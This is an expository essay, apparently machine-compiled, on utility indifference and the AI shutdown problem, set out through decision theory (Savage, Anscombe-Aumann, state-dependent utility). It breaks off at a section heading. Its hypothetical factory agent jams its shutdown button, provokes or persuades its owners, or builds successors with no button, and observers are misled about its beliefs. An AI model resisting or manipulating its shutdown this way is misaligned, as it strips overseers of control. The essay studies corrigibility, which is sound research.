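# Utility indifference to shutdown, and whether an agent's probabilities can be separated from its utilities

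## States, acts, preferences and the shutdown button

Utility indifference is a proposed design for artificial agents, meant to give an agent no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. The designer adjusts the agent's utilities, the numbers that represent how much it values outcomes, so that it expects the same utility whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. The proposal comes from AI safety research, but it raises an older problem in decision theory, the formal study of choice. Since Frank Ramsey's work in 1926, decision theorists have tried to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. Their standard method assumes that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever state the world is in. Utility indifference gives up that assumption for one event, the pressing of the button.

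### Two acts and their outcomes

Suppose an agent runs a small factory and values only the number of units the factory produces. In the morning it must commit to one of two plans. At noon the owners may press a button that shuts it down. Act A is one large production run that needs the agent's supervision until evening, so it yields 10 units if the agent is still running and none if it has been shut down. Act B is a slower line that needs no supervision once started, so it keeps producing after a shutdown and yields 6 units either way. The agent gives a press a probability of 0.2, and neither plan changes the chance of a press.

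A *state* is a way the world may be that is outside the agent's control. The factory case has two states: Press, in which someone presses the button, and No Press. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with, such as 6 units. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state, so act A is the rule "10 units in No Press, 0 in Press". The statistician Leonard Savage set out this scheme in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the scheme is attractive because the agent has beliefs only about states and desires only about outcomes.

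An agent *prefers* one act to another if it ranks the first higher; the factory agent, as shown later, prefers A to B. It is *indifferent* between two acts if it ranks them equally, as it would two production lines that both yield 6 units in every state. Many economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters for an artificial agent because an observer may have only its choices as evidence.

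The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability of the state in which it occurs:

EU(act) = P(No Press) × u(outcome in No Press) + P(Press) × u(outcome in Press)

If utility equals units produced, the expected utility of act A is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and that of act B is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.

| | No Press (0.8) | Press (0.2) | Expected utility |
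|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Act B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A *representation* of an agent's preferences is a pair of functions, one for probability and one for utility, whose expected utilities rank acts exactly as the agent does. If an agent prefers A to B, a probability of 0.2 for Press, together with utility equal to units, represents that preference. So does any other probability below 0.4, such as 0.3, which gives A an expected utility of 7. Many probabilities are therefore compatible with a single choice. Savage hoped that preferences over a large enough set of acts would be compatible with only one probability function, provided they obeyed certain axioms. One of these is the sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two acts share don't affect the choice between them.

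Even then, the utilities are not unique. A *positive affine transformation* multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If each utility u becomes 4u + 1, the factory's two acts score 33 and 25 instead of 8 and 6. A still scores higher, and no choice could reveal which scale is in use.

The transformation has to be the same in every state, though. If we add 100 to the utility of every outcome in Press and leave No Press unchanged, act A scores 28 and act B scores 26. The gap is still 2, so the agent still picks A, but it would now much prefer that someone press the button. Its choice between A and B doesn't reveal this preference, because neither act affects the chance of a press.

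### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the shutdown problem as a small, formal piece of a larger one. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and shutting a system down is the crudest correction there is. The philosopher Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the plainest statement. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. (Thornley uses "state" for the condition of the environment at a given time, as computer scientists do, and warns that decision theorists mean something else by it.)

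Without the competence requirement, an object that does nothing would satisfy the others, and Thornley worries that developers who must choose between obedient agents and useful ones may choose the useful ones. The agent must also not cause the button to be pressed because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button might do deliberate damage to make its programmers press it. Their list is longer than Thornley's because it also requires any agents that the first one builds to obey shutdown commands.

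The problem does not arise for existing simple systems. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which does not represent the fact that people could turn it off and has no means of stopping them. Whether it shuts down depends only on what its operators want. The problem arises when an agent can represent its own shutdown and influence whether it happens. Such an agent might disable the shutdown code, persuade the programmers not to press the button, or build a second agent that has no button. An agent that always did what people wanted would shut down on request and need no special design, but Thornley takes the button seriously because nobody can yet be sure that an agent will behave that way.

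### Why an ordinary maximiser resists

If the factory agent can also jam the button in the morning before doing act A, and jamming it lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit, it will jam the button. It is then certain of 9 units, whereas act A with the button left alone has an expected utility of 8. The agent would accept any reduction smaller than 2 units to jam the button, because the chance of a press lowers its expected utility by 2 units.

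This calculation gives no value to survival itself, so the agent would shut down without resisting if that made more units. Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of nearly any goal that an agent can serve better by running than by not running.

One possible fix is to give shutdown some value. Suppose the agent receives c units of utility, instead of 0, whenever it shuts down on command during act A. Leaving the button alone is then worth 8 + 0.2c and jamming it is still worth 9, so the agent jams whenever c is below 5. If c is above 10, the agent would rather have the button pressed than finish the run. Soares and colleagues proved the general version. When an action sets back the agent's ordinary goal but lowers the chance of a press, there is always a value of shutdown low enough to make the agent take it, and when such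 an action raises the chance of a press, there is always a value high enough. In the factory example, any c between 5 and 10 avoids both problems, but this range shrinks as jamming loses less utility. When jamming loses almost none, the agent jams at any c noticeably below 10, which leaves the designer only one safe value.

A designer could try to prevent interference by subtracting a large amount of utility whenever the agent blocks the button or deceives its owners. Soares and colleagues think this seemingly easier approach is a poor idea, because the agent would still have a reason to avoid shutdown and would look for methods that fall outside the designer's definition of blocking or deceiving. They compare it to fitting a refrigerating element inside a toaster that burns the bread, instead of building a toaster that doesn't burn it. The compensation terms that utility indifference adds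 to the value of shutdown are meant to remove the agent's reason to avoid it.

Jamming also upsets the division into states and acts. Savage's states must be *act-independent*, or unriggable, meaning that the agent's choice does not alter their probability. Press does not meet this condition once jamming is an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. She cannot treat the length of her life as a state, since smoking shortens it, and has to use something like her body's underlying reaction to tobacco. In the factory, one can redefine the states as "the owners reach for the button" and "they do not", and count what follows from their reaching as part of the outcome. Press is act-independent in the choice between A and B, but not when the agent can interfere with the button or influence the people who press it, which is where the agent's behaviour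 matters most.

### What an observer can tell

Suppose the owners watch the agent through the morning and it leaves the button alone. If they know that it values only units, they can infer from this choice that its probability for a press is below 0.1, because otherwise leaving the button alone during act A would not beat a sure 9 units.

This works only because the owners already know the utilities. Without that knowledge, they could not tell apart quite different agents that would all leave the button alone. One agent thinks a press is unlikely. At a probability of 0.05, act A is worth 9.5 and jamming is a waste. Another expects a press with probability 0.2 but values being shut down at 10, the same as a finished run. A third believes the owners will press the button only if the units have a dangerous fault, so it counts every unit made in that case as a loss of 1. For this agent, leaving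 the button alone is still worth 8, while jamming is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4.

These agents behave differently when circumstances change. The agent that thought a press unlikely will jam the button once it hears that the owners are nervous. The agent that was indifferent to a press will jam it if a better order raises the value of the finished run to 20, unless the value of shutdown rises to match. The agent that takes a press as advice will go along with the owners for as long as it thinks they know something it does not. Soares and colleagues doubt that this deference would hold in the cases that matter. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to steer it by voicing their displeasure. The agent is uncertain about the details of its goal, but not about the mistaken procedure its programmers gave it for settling them. It would therefore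 find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it had finished handing them out.

The same problem arises with people. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) describes a political expert who is convinced that a certain candidate will win an election, but who regards his victory as such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. Anyone who tried to infer her forecast from her bets would get it badly wrong, because money she receives only if he wins is worthless to her.

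The factory agent can mislead an observer in this way. Suppose it cares about units in No Press but not about units that arrive after a shutdown. Act A is then worth 10 × P(No Press) and act B is worth 6 × P(No Press), so it picks A unless it is certain of a press. An observer who assumes that utility equals units will conclude that the agent puts the chance of a press below 0.4, even though the agent may put it at 0.9. Baccelli (2019) analysed bets on events that an agent can influence, as the factory agent can when it is near its button, and found that they do not generally overcome the difficulty.

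The probabilities in a representation may also fail to match anything inside the agent. Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* stresses that a theorem like Savage's shows only that an agent *can* be represented as maximising expected utility. Treating the derived probabilities as the agent's actual beliefs requires an extra assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts this but suggests that beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of preferences that fit expected utility theory so well. That is a reasonable guess about people but less obviously so about machines, and Thornley notes that talk of what an agent knows and wants can be read as talk of how it acts. A designer may have written the figure 0.2 into a program that would make exactly the same choices with a different figure.

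What can an agent's choices show about its beliefs about its own shutdown? If a designer gets the agent to leave the button alone by changing the utility it assigns to a press, does this leave those beliefs as they were, change them, or only stop them from affecting what the agent does?

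## 1954 to 1963: how probability was first separated from utility

The factory's owners could infer their agent's beliefs from its choices only because they already knew its utilities. Savage's theory is meant to derive both beliefs and utilities from preferences alone. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) imagined a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. Onlookers offer him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, Savage argued, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one.

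The onlookers also promise to exchange his eggs for two good ones whatever he finds. Without this promise, a rotten egg might leave the man short of breakfast, and a dollar might then be worth more to him than usual. An agent that bets on its own shutdown has no such guarantee, since pressing the shutdown button may change how much its winnings are worth to it.

Savage preferred this method to asking the man what he thought, because an observer could in principle find any belief that affected the man's decisions by watching what he chose. A belief that appeared only in answers to questions would have no bearing on those decisions.

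One bet compares two events. To get a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, Savage assumed seven postulates about preferences among acts, which he numbered P1 to P7. (P7 concerns acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, so it plays no part in examples like the factory.)

### Order and the sure-thing principle

P1 requires the agent's preferences over acts to form a *weak order*. Given any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If it ranks f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, it also ranks f at least as high as h.

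Savage admitted that an observer can't easily tell preference from indifference, because an agent forced to choose will pick something either way. He suggested adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts, since an indifferent agent should then pick the act with the bonus, but he conceded that this assumes the observer knows what counts as a bonus. He also considered allowing some pairs of acts to be incomparable, which some recent shutdown proposals depend on, but guessed that this would be a blind alley.

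Savage knew that people often violate the postulates. He used them mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, as one uses logic to check one's beliefs. A designer might build an artificial agent to a standard that no person meets, so evidence of human inconsistency doesn't settle whether the theory fits a machine.

P2 is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win. He therefore buys, even though he does not know who will win.

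This reasoning refers to what the businessman would do if he knew something, and Savage wanted a postulate that referred only to preferences among acts. Take any event B and four acts with the following outcomes, where each letter may stand for a whole pattern of outcomes if B contains many states:

| | If B occurs | If B does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| f | a | c |
| g | b | c |
| f′ | a | d |
| g′ | b | d |

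Under P2, an agent that prefers f to g also prefers f′ to g′. The acts f and g differ only inside B and share c outside it, so replacing c with d should not affect the choice.

P2 makes it possible to define *conditional preference*. An agent prefers f to g given an event if it prefers f to g once both have been altered to agree whenever the event doesn't happen. Under P2, the preference is the same whichever such alteration is used. The factory's owners can therefore find out what their agent prefers given Press without pressing the button. They offer it a choice between acts A and B, both altered to yield 3 units if nobody presses the button. After a press, the altered A yields nothing and the altered B yields 6 units, so an agent that values only units chooses the altered B.

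The businessman's inference now follows as a theorem. If the agent ranks f at least as high as g both given B and given not-B, then changing g into f, first inside B and then outside it, never makes the act worse, so the agent ranks f at least as high as g overall.

Savage also uses conditional preference to define *null* events. An event is null if, given that event, the agent is indifferent between all acts. He took this to mean that the agent considers the event virtually impossible, except when every event is null, which would suggest instead that the agent doesn't care what happens to it. Savage excluded this case with P5, which requires the agent to prefer at least one outcome to another.

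P5 allows an agent to stop caring in one particular event. The factory agent that puts no value on units after a shutdown is indifferent between all acts given Press. Press is therefore null for it, even if the agent gives a press a probability of 0.9.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais raised the main objection to the sure-thing principle, and Savage discussed it at length. Suppose you can choose either $500,000 for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain $500,000. Now suppose the choice is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people choose the gamble on $2,500,000, because the chances are nearly equal and the prize is much larger.

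No utility function permits both choices. Taking the certain $500,000 requires

u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking the 10% chance of $2,500,000 requires

0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(500,000) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives the reverse of the inequality just derived.

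Savage admitted that he had made both choices himself when he first saw the problem, and that they still attracted him. He changed his mind after setting the gambles out as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% of $500,000 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
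| 11% chance of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 10% chance of $2,500,000 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the ticket drawn is numbered 12 to 100, the choice makes no difference in either problem. If it is numbered 1 to 11, both problems come down to whether to give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. Savage decided he would not, so he reversed his second choice and took the 11% chance of $500,000. He felt that he had corrected an error. He compared the error to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who considers an extra $93.85 for a radio trifling, then realizes he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

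He did not claim to have refuted Allais. Anyone who keeps both preferences after careful thought, he wrote, must abandon or modify the principle.

A person who keeps both choices might say that drawing ticket 1 and getting nothing is worse after turning down a guaranteed $500,000 than after turning down an 11% chance of it. Savage could count this regret as part of the outcome. The zeros in the ticket 1 column would then stand for different outcomes, and the two choices would no longer violate the sure-thing principle, which rules out particular choices only after someone has fixed which outcomes count as the same. But Savage was wary of redefining outcomes in this way. He gave the example of a flier who risks his life on a stunt, apparently for nothing. One can say that the flier wanted a reputation for courage, or that he needed to prove his courage to himself, and with enough explanations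 of this kind the theory becomes a tautology.

### From prizes to probabilities

This question about outcomes matters because of P3. Under P3, an agent that prefers one outcome to another has the same preference given any event that is not null. An agent that prefers 10 units to 6 must therefore still prefer 10 units given Press, unless Press is null.

Savage tested this on a man who is going on a picnic and can afford only one of two things, a tennis racket or a bathing suit. He prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic would not be near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are the outcomes, P3 fails. Savage replied that buying the bathing suit is an act, and that the real outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim. He thought that if one described the outcomes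 fully enough, their ranking would no longer depend on the location.

This defence creates a problem because Savage's theory also uses *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state, and a refreshing swim is not available at a picnic far from water. In the factory, "10 units" could in principle arrive whether or not someone presses the button, but "10 units while the agent is still running" could not arrive after the agent has been shut down. If the outcomes are described with little detail, the agent may rank them differently after a press, which violates P3, but if they are described fully, some of the acts that the theory requires are impossible.

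P4 lets us compare an agent's probabilities through its bets. A bet on event E gives the better of two outcomes if E occurs and the worse if it does not. Savage defined E as at least as probable as F, for the agent, if the agent ranks the bet on E at least as high as a bet on F with the same two outcomes. P4 ensures that this ranking does not depend on the prizes, so the man with the eggs should name the same egg for a penny as for a dollar. Savage allowed that someone might answer differently for a dollar because a penny was not worth the trouble of thinking, but he set this aside by assuming that thinking takes no effort.

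P1 to P5 are enough to make these comparisons behave like probabilities. For example, if the agent thinks E more probable than F, it also thinks "E or G" more probable than "F or G", as long as G cannot occur together with either. Adding G means that both bets also win if G occurs, and P2 ensures that this doesn't affect the choice between them.

Savage used P6 to turn these comparisons into numbers. If an agent prefers one act to another, P6 requires that the states can be divided so finely that changing either act's outcome in any single part, even to a terrible one, would not reverse the preference. Savage defended P6 with the example of a coin. A long enough series of tosses provides such a division, since any particular sequence of heads and tails is very improbable.

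Suppose that the factory agent considers all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses equally probable. If it would rather bet on Press than on 204 of these sequences, but would rather bet on 205 of them than on Press, its probability for Press lies between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or roughly 0.2. More tosses narrow the range. Savage proved, without assuming that the coin is fair, that only one probability function fits all such comparisons.

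Once the probabilities are known, the agent's utilities can be found with a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already developed for gambles with given probabilities. The utilities of 0 and 10 units can be set at 0 and 10. If the agent is indifferent between 6 units for certain and a 0.6 probability of 10 units with nothing otherwise, then 6 units have a utility of 6.

### Lotteries as outcomes

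Savage's proof is long, and P6 requires infinitely many states, so Press and No Press alone cannot satisfy it. Sarin and Wakker's *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility* (1997) lists several attempts between 1949 and 1964 to simplify Savage's theory by giving the agent a physical randomising device such as a roulette wheel. The version that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963 became the most popular.

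Anscombe and Aumann assumed that some probabilities, such as those of a roulette wheel, are objective, and used them to measure the others. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) explains that an act in this scheme is like a bet on a horse race that pays out in roulette tickets. The state is which horse wins. For each state, the act specifies a lottery with known probabilities, and the wheel then decides the prize.

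We can find the agent's probability for Press using a best prize of 10 units and a worst of 0. The agent compares an act that yields 10 units if someone presses the button, and none otherwise, with a spin of the wheel that yields 10 units with probability p. Its probability for Press is the value of p at which it is indifferent between the two. The factory agent would be indifferent at 0.2.

In their original paper Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the agent maximises expected utility over ordinary roulette lotteries and also over lotteries whose prizes are themselves horse bets. They linked the two with a monotonicity condition and an assumption that the agent does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Most later work uses a version due to Peter Fishburn (1970), in which one mixes two acts state by state. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a half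 chance of the lottery that each of them gives there. Fishburn's version has five axioms:

- Order: the agent's preferences form a weak order, as in P1.
- Independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
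- Monotonicity: if the agent ranks the lottery that f gives at least as high as the lottery that g gives in every state, it ranks f at least as high as g.
- Non-triviality: the agent prefers some act to another, as P5 ensures in Savage's system.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some probability function over states and some non-constant utility function over prizes together represent those preferences.

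Allais's objection still applies when a roulette wheel sets the probabilities, because both of his problems are choices between lotteries with known probabilities. People who choose the certain $500,000 in one and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the other violate the independence axiom.

Under monotonicity, an agent ranks lotteries the same way whatever state it receives them in, so the axiom takes over the role of P3. Many textbooks replace monotonicity with a *state-independence* axiom, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another in some non-null state has the same preference in every other non-null state. The lecture notes *von Neumann & Morgenstern Expected Utility Anscombe & Aumann Setting* (2018) include an exercise about a woman who would rather have an umbrella in the rain and a hat in the sun than either item in all weathers. Her preference between the two items depends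 on the weather, so she violates state-independence.

### What each axiom contributes

Without state-independence, the remaining axioms still give a simple result. Order, independence and continuity hold if and only if a sum with one term for each state represents the agent's preferences:

V(f) = w_No Press(f(No Press)) + w_Press(f(Press))

Each function w_s gives the contribution of state s to the act's value. This is the *additive representation*, and it contains no probabilities. The value of w_Press(6) might be large because the agent thinks a press is likely or because it cares a lot about what it gets after one.

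The sum comes from independence. Write (p, q) for the act that gives lottery p in No Press and lottery q in Press, and fix a reference act (r, t). A half-and-half mixture of (p, q) and (r, t) gives exactly the same lotteries as a half-and-half mixture of (p, t) and (r, q). Independence and continuity guarantee a function V whose value for a mixture is the average of its values for the acts in it. Therefore

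V(p, q) + V(r, t) = V(p, t) + V(r, q),

and so

V(p, q) = V(p, t) + [V(r, q) − V(r, t)].

When the reference act is fixed, V(p, t) depends only on what the agent gets in No Press, and the bracketed part depends only on what it gets in Press.

The sure-thing principle can produce the same kind of sum without lotteries, but only if at least three states are not null. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) gives the theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. The theorem covers a finite number of states and outcomes measured in money. It also assumes that preferences are continuous and that more money is better in every non-null state.

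An example shows why two states are not enough. Suppose an agent scores an act by adding up what it yields in No Press and in Press, and then adds the lower of the two yields again, out of caution. Raising either yield always raises the score, so the agent satisfies the sure-thing principle. Write (0, 6) for an act that yields nothing in No Press and 6 units in Press. The agent is indifferent between (0, 6) and (2, 2), which both score 6, and between (2, 8) and (3, 6), which both score 12. If a sum represented its preferences, then

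w_No Press(0) + w_Press(6) = w_No Press(2) + w_Press(2)

w_No Press(2) + w_Press(8) = w_No Press(3) + w_Press(6).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms gives w_No Press(0) + w_Press(8) = w_No Press(3) + w_Press(2). The agent would therefore have to be indifferent between (0, 8) and (3, 2), but it scores them 8 and 7. With only two states, the sure-thing principle ensures only that the ranking of yields in one state does not depend on the yield in the other. With a third state, it also requires that the way the agent trades yields between two states does not depend on what it gets in the third.

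A theorist who wants to keep just Press and No Press therefore has to add something. Adding lotteries is enough, because the argument from mixtures works for two states. It is also enough to add what measurement theorists call the Thomsen condition, which requires that whenever an agent has a pair of indifferences like those in the example, it also has the indifference that follows from adding them up.

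To get from the sum to a probability, one must split each w_s into a probability and a utility function that is the same in every state. With lotteries, state-independence is enough. If the agent is indifferent between 6 units for certain and a 0.6 chance of 10 units in one state, it must have the same indifference in the other. In both states, then, w_s(6) lies six-tenths of the way from w_s(0) to w_s(10). The same holds for every other prize, so the functions for different states have the same shape and differ only in scale and starting point:

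w_s(x) = a_s × u(x) + b_s

The constants b_s add the same amount to every act, so they don't affect choices between acts. Dividing each a_s by the sum of all the a_s gives the probabilities. If an observer finds that w_No Press(x) = 4x and w_Press(x) = x, the common utility is u(x) = x and the probabilities of No Press and Press are 4/5 and 1/5.

Savage has no lotteries at this stage, and without them P3 is too weak to make the utility function the same in every state. Suppose that w_No Press(x) = x and w_Press(x) = 2√x. More units are better in both states, so P3 holds. If the prize is 1 unit, a bet on Press is worth 2 and a bet on No Press is worth 1. If the prize is 9 units, a bet on Press is worth 6 and a bet on No Press is worth 9. The agent seems to think Press more likely when the prize is small and less likely when it is large, which P4 forbids. Wakker and Zank point out that P3 ensures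 only that outcomes are ranked the same way in every state, and that P4 is mainly responsible for making the utility function the same. They drop P4, keep the sure-thing principle, and obtain an additive representation for infinitely many states, but no probability can be identified from it.

| | Savage | Anscombe and Aumann |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking of all acts | P1 | Order |
| A separate contribution from each state | P2 | Independence, with continuity |
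| The same order of outcomes in each non-null state | P3 | Monotonicity or state-independence |
| One utility function for all states | P4, with P3 | Monotonicity or state-independence, because the outcomes are lotteries |
| Exact numerical probabilities | P6 | The roulette wheel, with continuity |

### What is unique

The Anscombe–Aumann theorem, as Bastianello and Vergopoulos state it in its usual form, says that the probability function is unique and the utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Savage's theorem has a uniqueness result of the same form.

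The claim holds only among representations that use one utility function for every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni's view that this restriction is a convention that the axioms do not imply. In the factory, the observer found that going from 6 units to 10 adds 16 to the sum in No Press and 4 in Press. Under the convention, those 4 extra units are worth the same in both states, so the whole 4-to-1 ratio must come from the probabilities. The axioms guarantee that the ratio is the same for every pair of outcomes, but they do not determine how much of it reflects belief and how much reflects concern. Later writers showed that without the convention, other probabilities fit the same preferences equally well.

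The choices determine the functions w_s, apart from a common positive multiplier and a separate constant for each state. These functions are enough to predict every choice between acts. The convention matters for saying what the agent believes.

### Acts that change the probabilities

The theorems also require the states to be independent of the agent's acts, because a representation uses a single probability for Press to evaluate every act. The businessman's reasoning would fail if buying the property affected who won the election.

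The factory agent's decision about jamming the button shows how this can go wrong. The agent expects more units if it jams the button, because jamming makes No Press certain. But if the states are Press and No Press, leaving the button alone yields 0 units in Press and 10 in No Press, while jamming yields 1 less in each. Leaving the button alone is therefore better in both states, so the sure-thing principle seems to recommend it.

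Savage's general advice was to describe the states more carefully. In one of his examples, a man finishing an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. Someone might object that he also does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Savage replied that there are then four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Redefining the factory's states by whether the owners reach for the button follows the same advice. Leaving the button alone then yields 0 if they reach for it and 10 if they do not, jamming it yields 9 either way, and the sure-thing principle no longer favours either act.

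The advice is harder to follow when the agent can influence the owners. Economists call it *moral hazard* when a decision-maker can affect which state occurs, and Baccelli notes that decision theorists usually assume this doesn't happen. An agent's bets on such a state may not reveal what it would believe about the state if it didn't interfere. If the factory agent can provoke its owners into pressing the button, it may prefer a bet that pays 1,000 units if they press it to a roulette ticket that pays 1,000 units with probability 0.9. An observer who applied Anscombe and Aumann's method would conclude that the agent had expected a press all along, although it may have thought one unlikely until someone offered it the bet.

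## 1961 to 1990: why state-dependent utility leaves probability undetermined

Suppose the factory agent can't influence the button or its owners, so moral hazard can't mislead an observer, and its preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. An observer who compares the agent's bets on Press with roulette tickets, as Anscombe and Aumann proposed, infers a probability of 0.2. This inference depends on the convention that a unit is worth the same to the agent in both states. Without that convention, the same choices fit any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

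### Rescaling beliefs and utilities

Suppose that a probability function p and a utility function u_s for each state s together represent an agent's preferences. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states, of p(s) × u_s(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome that f yields in s. Now take any other probability function q that is positive in the same states as p, and define

v_s(x) = p(s) × u_s(x) / q(s).

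Multiplying v_s(x) by q(s) gives p(s) × u_s(x), so every act has the same expected utility under q and v as under p and u. The new pair therefore represents the agent's preferences equally well.

In the factory, p(Press) is 0.2 and utility equals units. If q(Press) is 0.5, the utilities become 0.4u in Press and 1.6u in No Press. Act A is then worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8, and act B is worth 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 6, as before. The roulette test also gives the same result. A bet of 10 units on Press is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and a ticket that yields 10 units with probability 0.2 in either state is worth 0.2 × (0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4) = 2.

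| Probability of Press | Utility of a unit in Press | Utility of a unit in No Press | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.80 | 8 | 6 |

An agent makes the same choices whichever of these rows it fits. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) infers that an observer could treat every agent that obeys Savage's postulates as believing all states equally probable, and attribute every difference in the agents' behaviour to their utilities.

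The choices determine only the products p(s) × u_s (the functions w_s of the additive representation), up to the multiplier and constants already mentioned. P3 and P4 can't narrow the range further, because they are conditions on preferences and the preferences are the same in every row. So they can't rule out an agent that cares half as much about every unit after a press.

Rescaling limits what an observer can learn about desires much less. Baccelli points out that it preserves the order of the outcomes, the comparisons between differences in utility and the usual measure of risk aversion within each state that isn't null. Most decision theorists ask nothing more of a utility function, but the factory's owners also want to know how much the agent cares about units after a press compared with units when nobody presses. This comparison changes from row to row.

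Ramsey had tried to start from an event that an agent treats as an even bet. If the agent is always indifferent between a bet on the event and the same bet against it, whatever the prizes, the event should have a probability of one half. But the same indifference fits a probability of one third if every prize is worth twice as much when the event occurs, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. Ramsey also required the event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't care whether it happens. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem is already solved, since we can't tell from the agent's bets alone whether the event is neutral.

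A single utility function is simpler, but this is a weak defence of the convention. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that simplicity is a good reason to keep an assumption that is theoretically central but only approximately true of behaviour. State-independent utility doesn't fit this description. When both kinds of representation exist, no behaviour is evidence for or against it, and insurance economists do without it. If the agent's program is meant to value units differently after a press, a designer has a further reason to doubt the convention, because the simplest account of the agent's choices would be wrong about how the agent works.

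### States in which nothing is at stake

The formula for v_s divides by q(s), so q cannot be zero where p is positive and the agent cares about the outcome. If q(Press) were zero, an act's outcomes after a press would add nothing to its expected utility, whatever their utilities. So if an agent pays any amount for a bet on Press, every representation must give Press a positive probability, but the observer can infer nothing more precise about that probability.

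If Press is null, Savage's theorem gives it a probability of zero. A positive probability fits the agent's preferences just as well if all outcomes in Press have the same utility.

One agent is certain that nobody will press the button and values each unit at 1, so an act that yields x units in No Press is worth x to it. A second agent puts the probability of Press at 0.9, values each unit in No Press at 10, and values every outcome after a press at 5. The same act is worth 0.1 × 10x + 0.9 × 5, or x + 4.5, to this agent. The extra 4.5 is the same for every act, so the two agents rank all acts identically. Both choose act A over act B, and neither would give up anything for a bet that pays only after a press.

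Baccelli calls Press *cognitively null* for the first agent, which thinks it impossible, and *conatively null* for the second, which has nothing at stake in it. Savage's theorem treats every null event as cognitively null. In 1990 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane wrote that null states were the only constraint on which probabilities could fit a given set of preferences. Baccelli shows that the constraint is weaker than this suggests, because null states need not have probability zero. The exact condition is that q is positive in every non-null state. In a null state, q can be any value that is at least 0 and less than 1.

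Constant utility in Press means that the agent doesn't care which outcome it gets after a press, but it may still care a great deal whether the press happens. The second agent would make the same choices among acts that don't affect whether the button is pressed if its constant were 5, a million or minus a million. If it could reach the button, it would want to press it when the constant was high enough and jam it when the constant was low enough. The first agent would have no reason to jam the button, because it was sure nobody would press it.

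An agent may also be indifferent to whether someone presses the button and yet care which outcome follows. In the factory example, the agent would be indifferent between Press and No Press during act A if shutdown were worth 10, but it could still prefer one way of shutting down to another. Utility indifference makes expected utility equal in the two states, but it does not require utility to be constant within Press. Depending on the details of its design, an agent built this way may nevertheless choose as if Press had probability zero, an effect called *effective disbelief*.

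### Insurance and a dangerous operation

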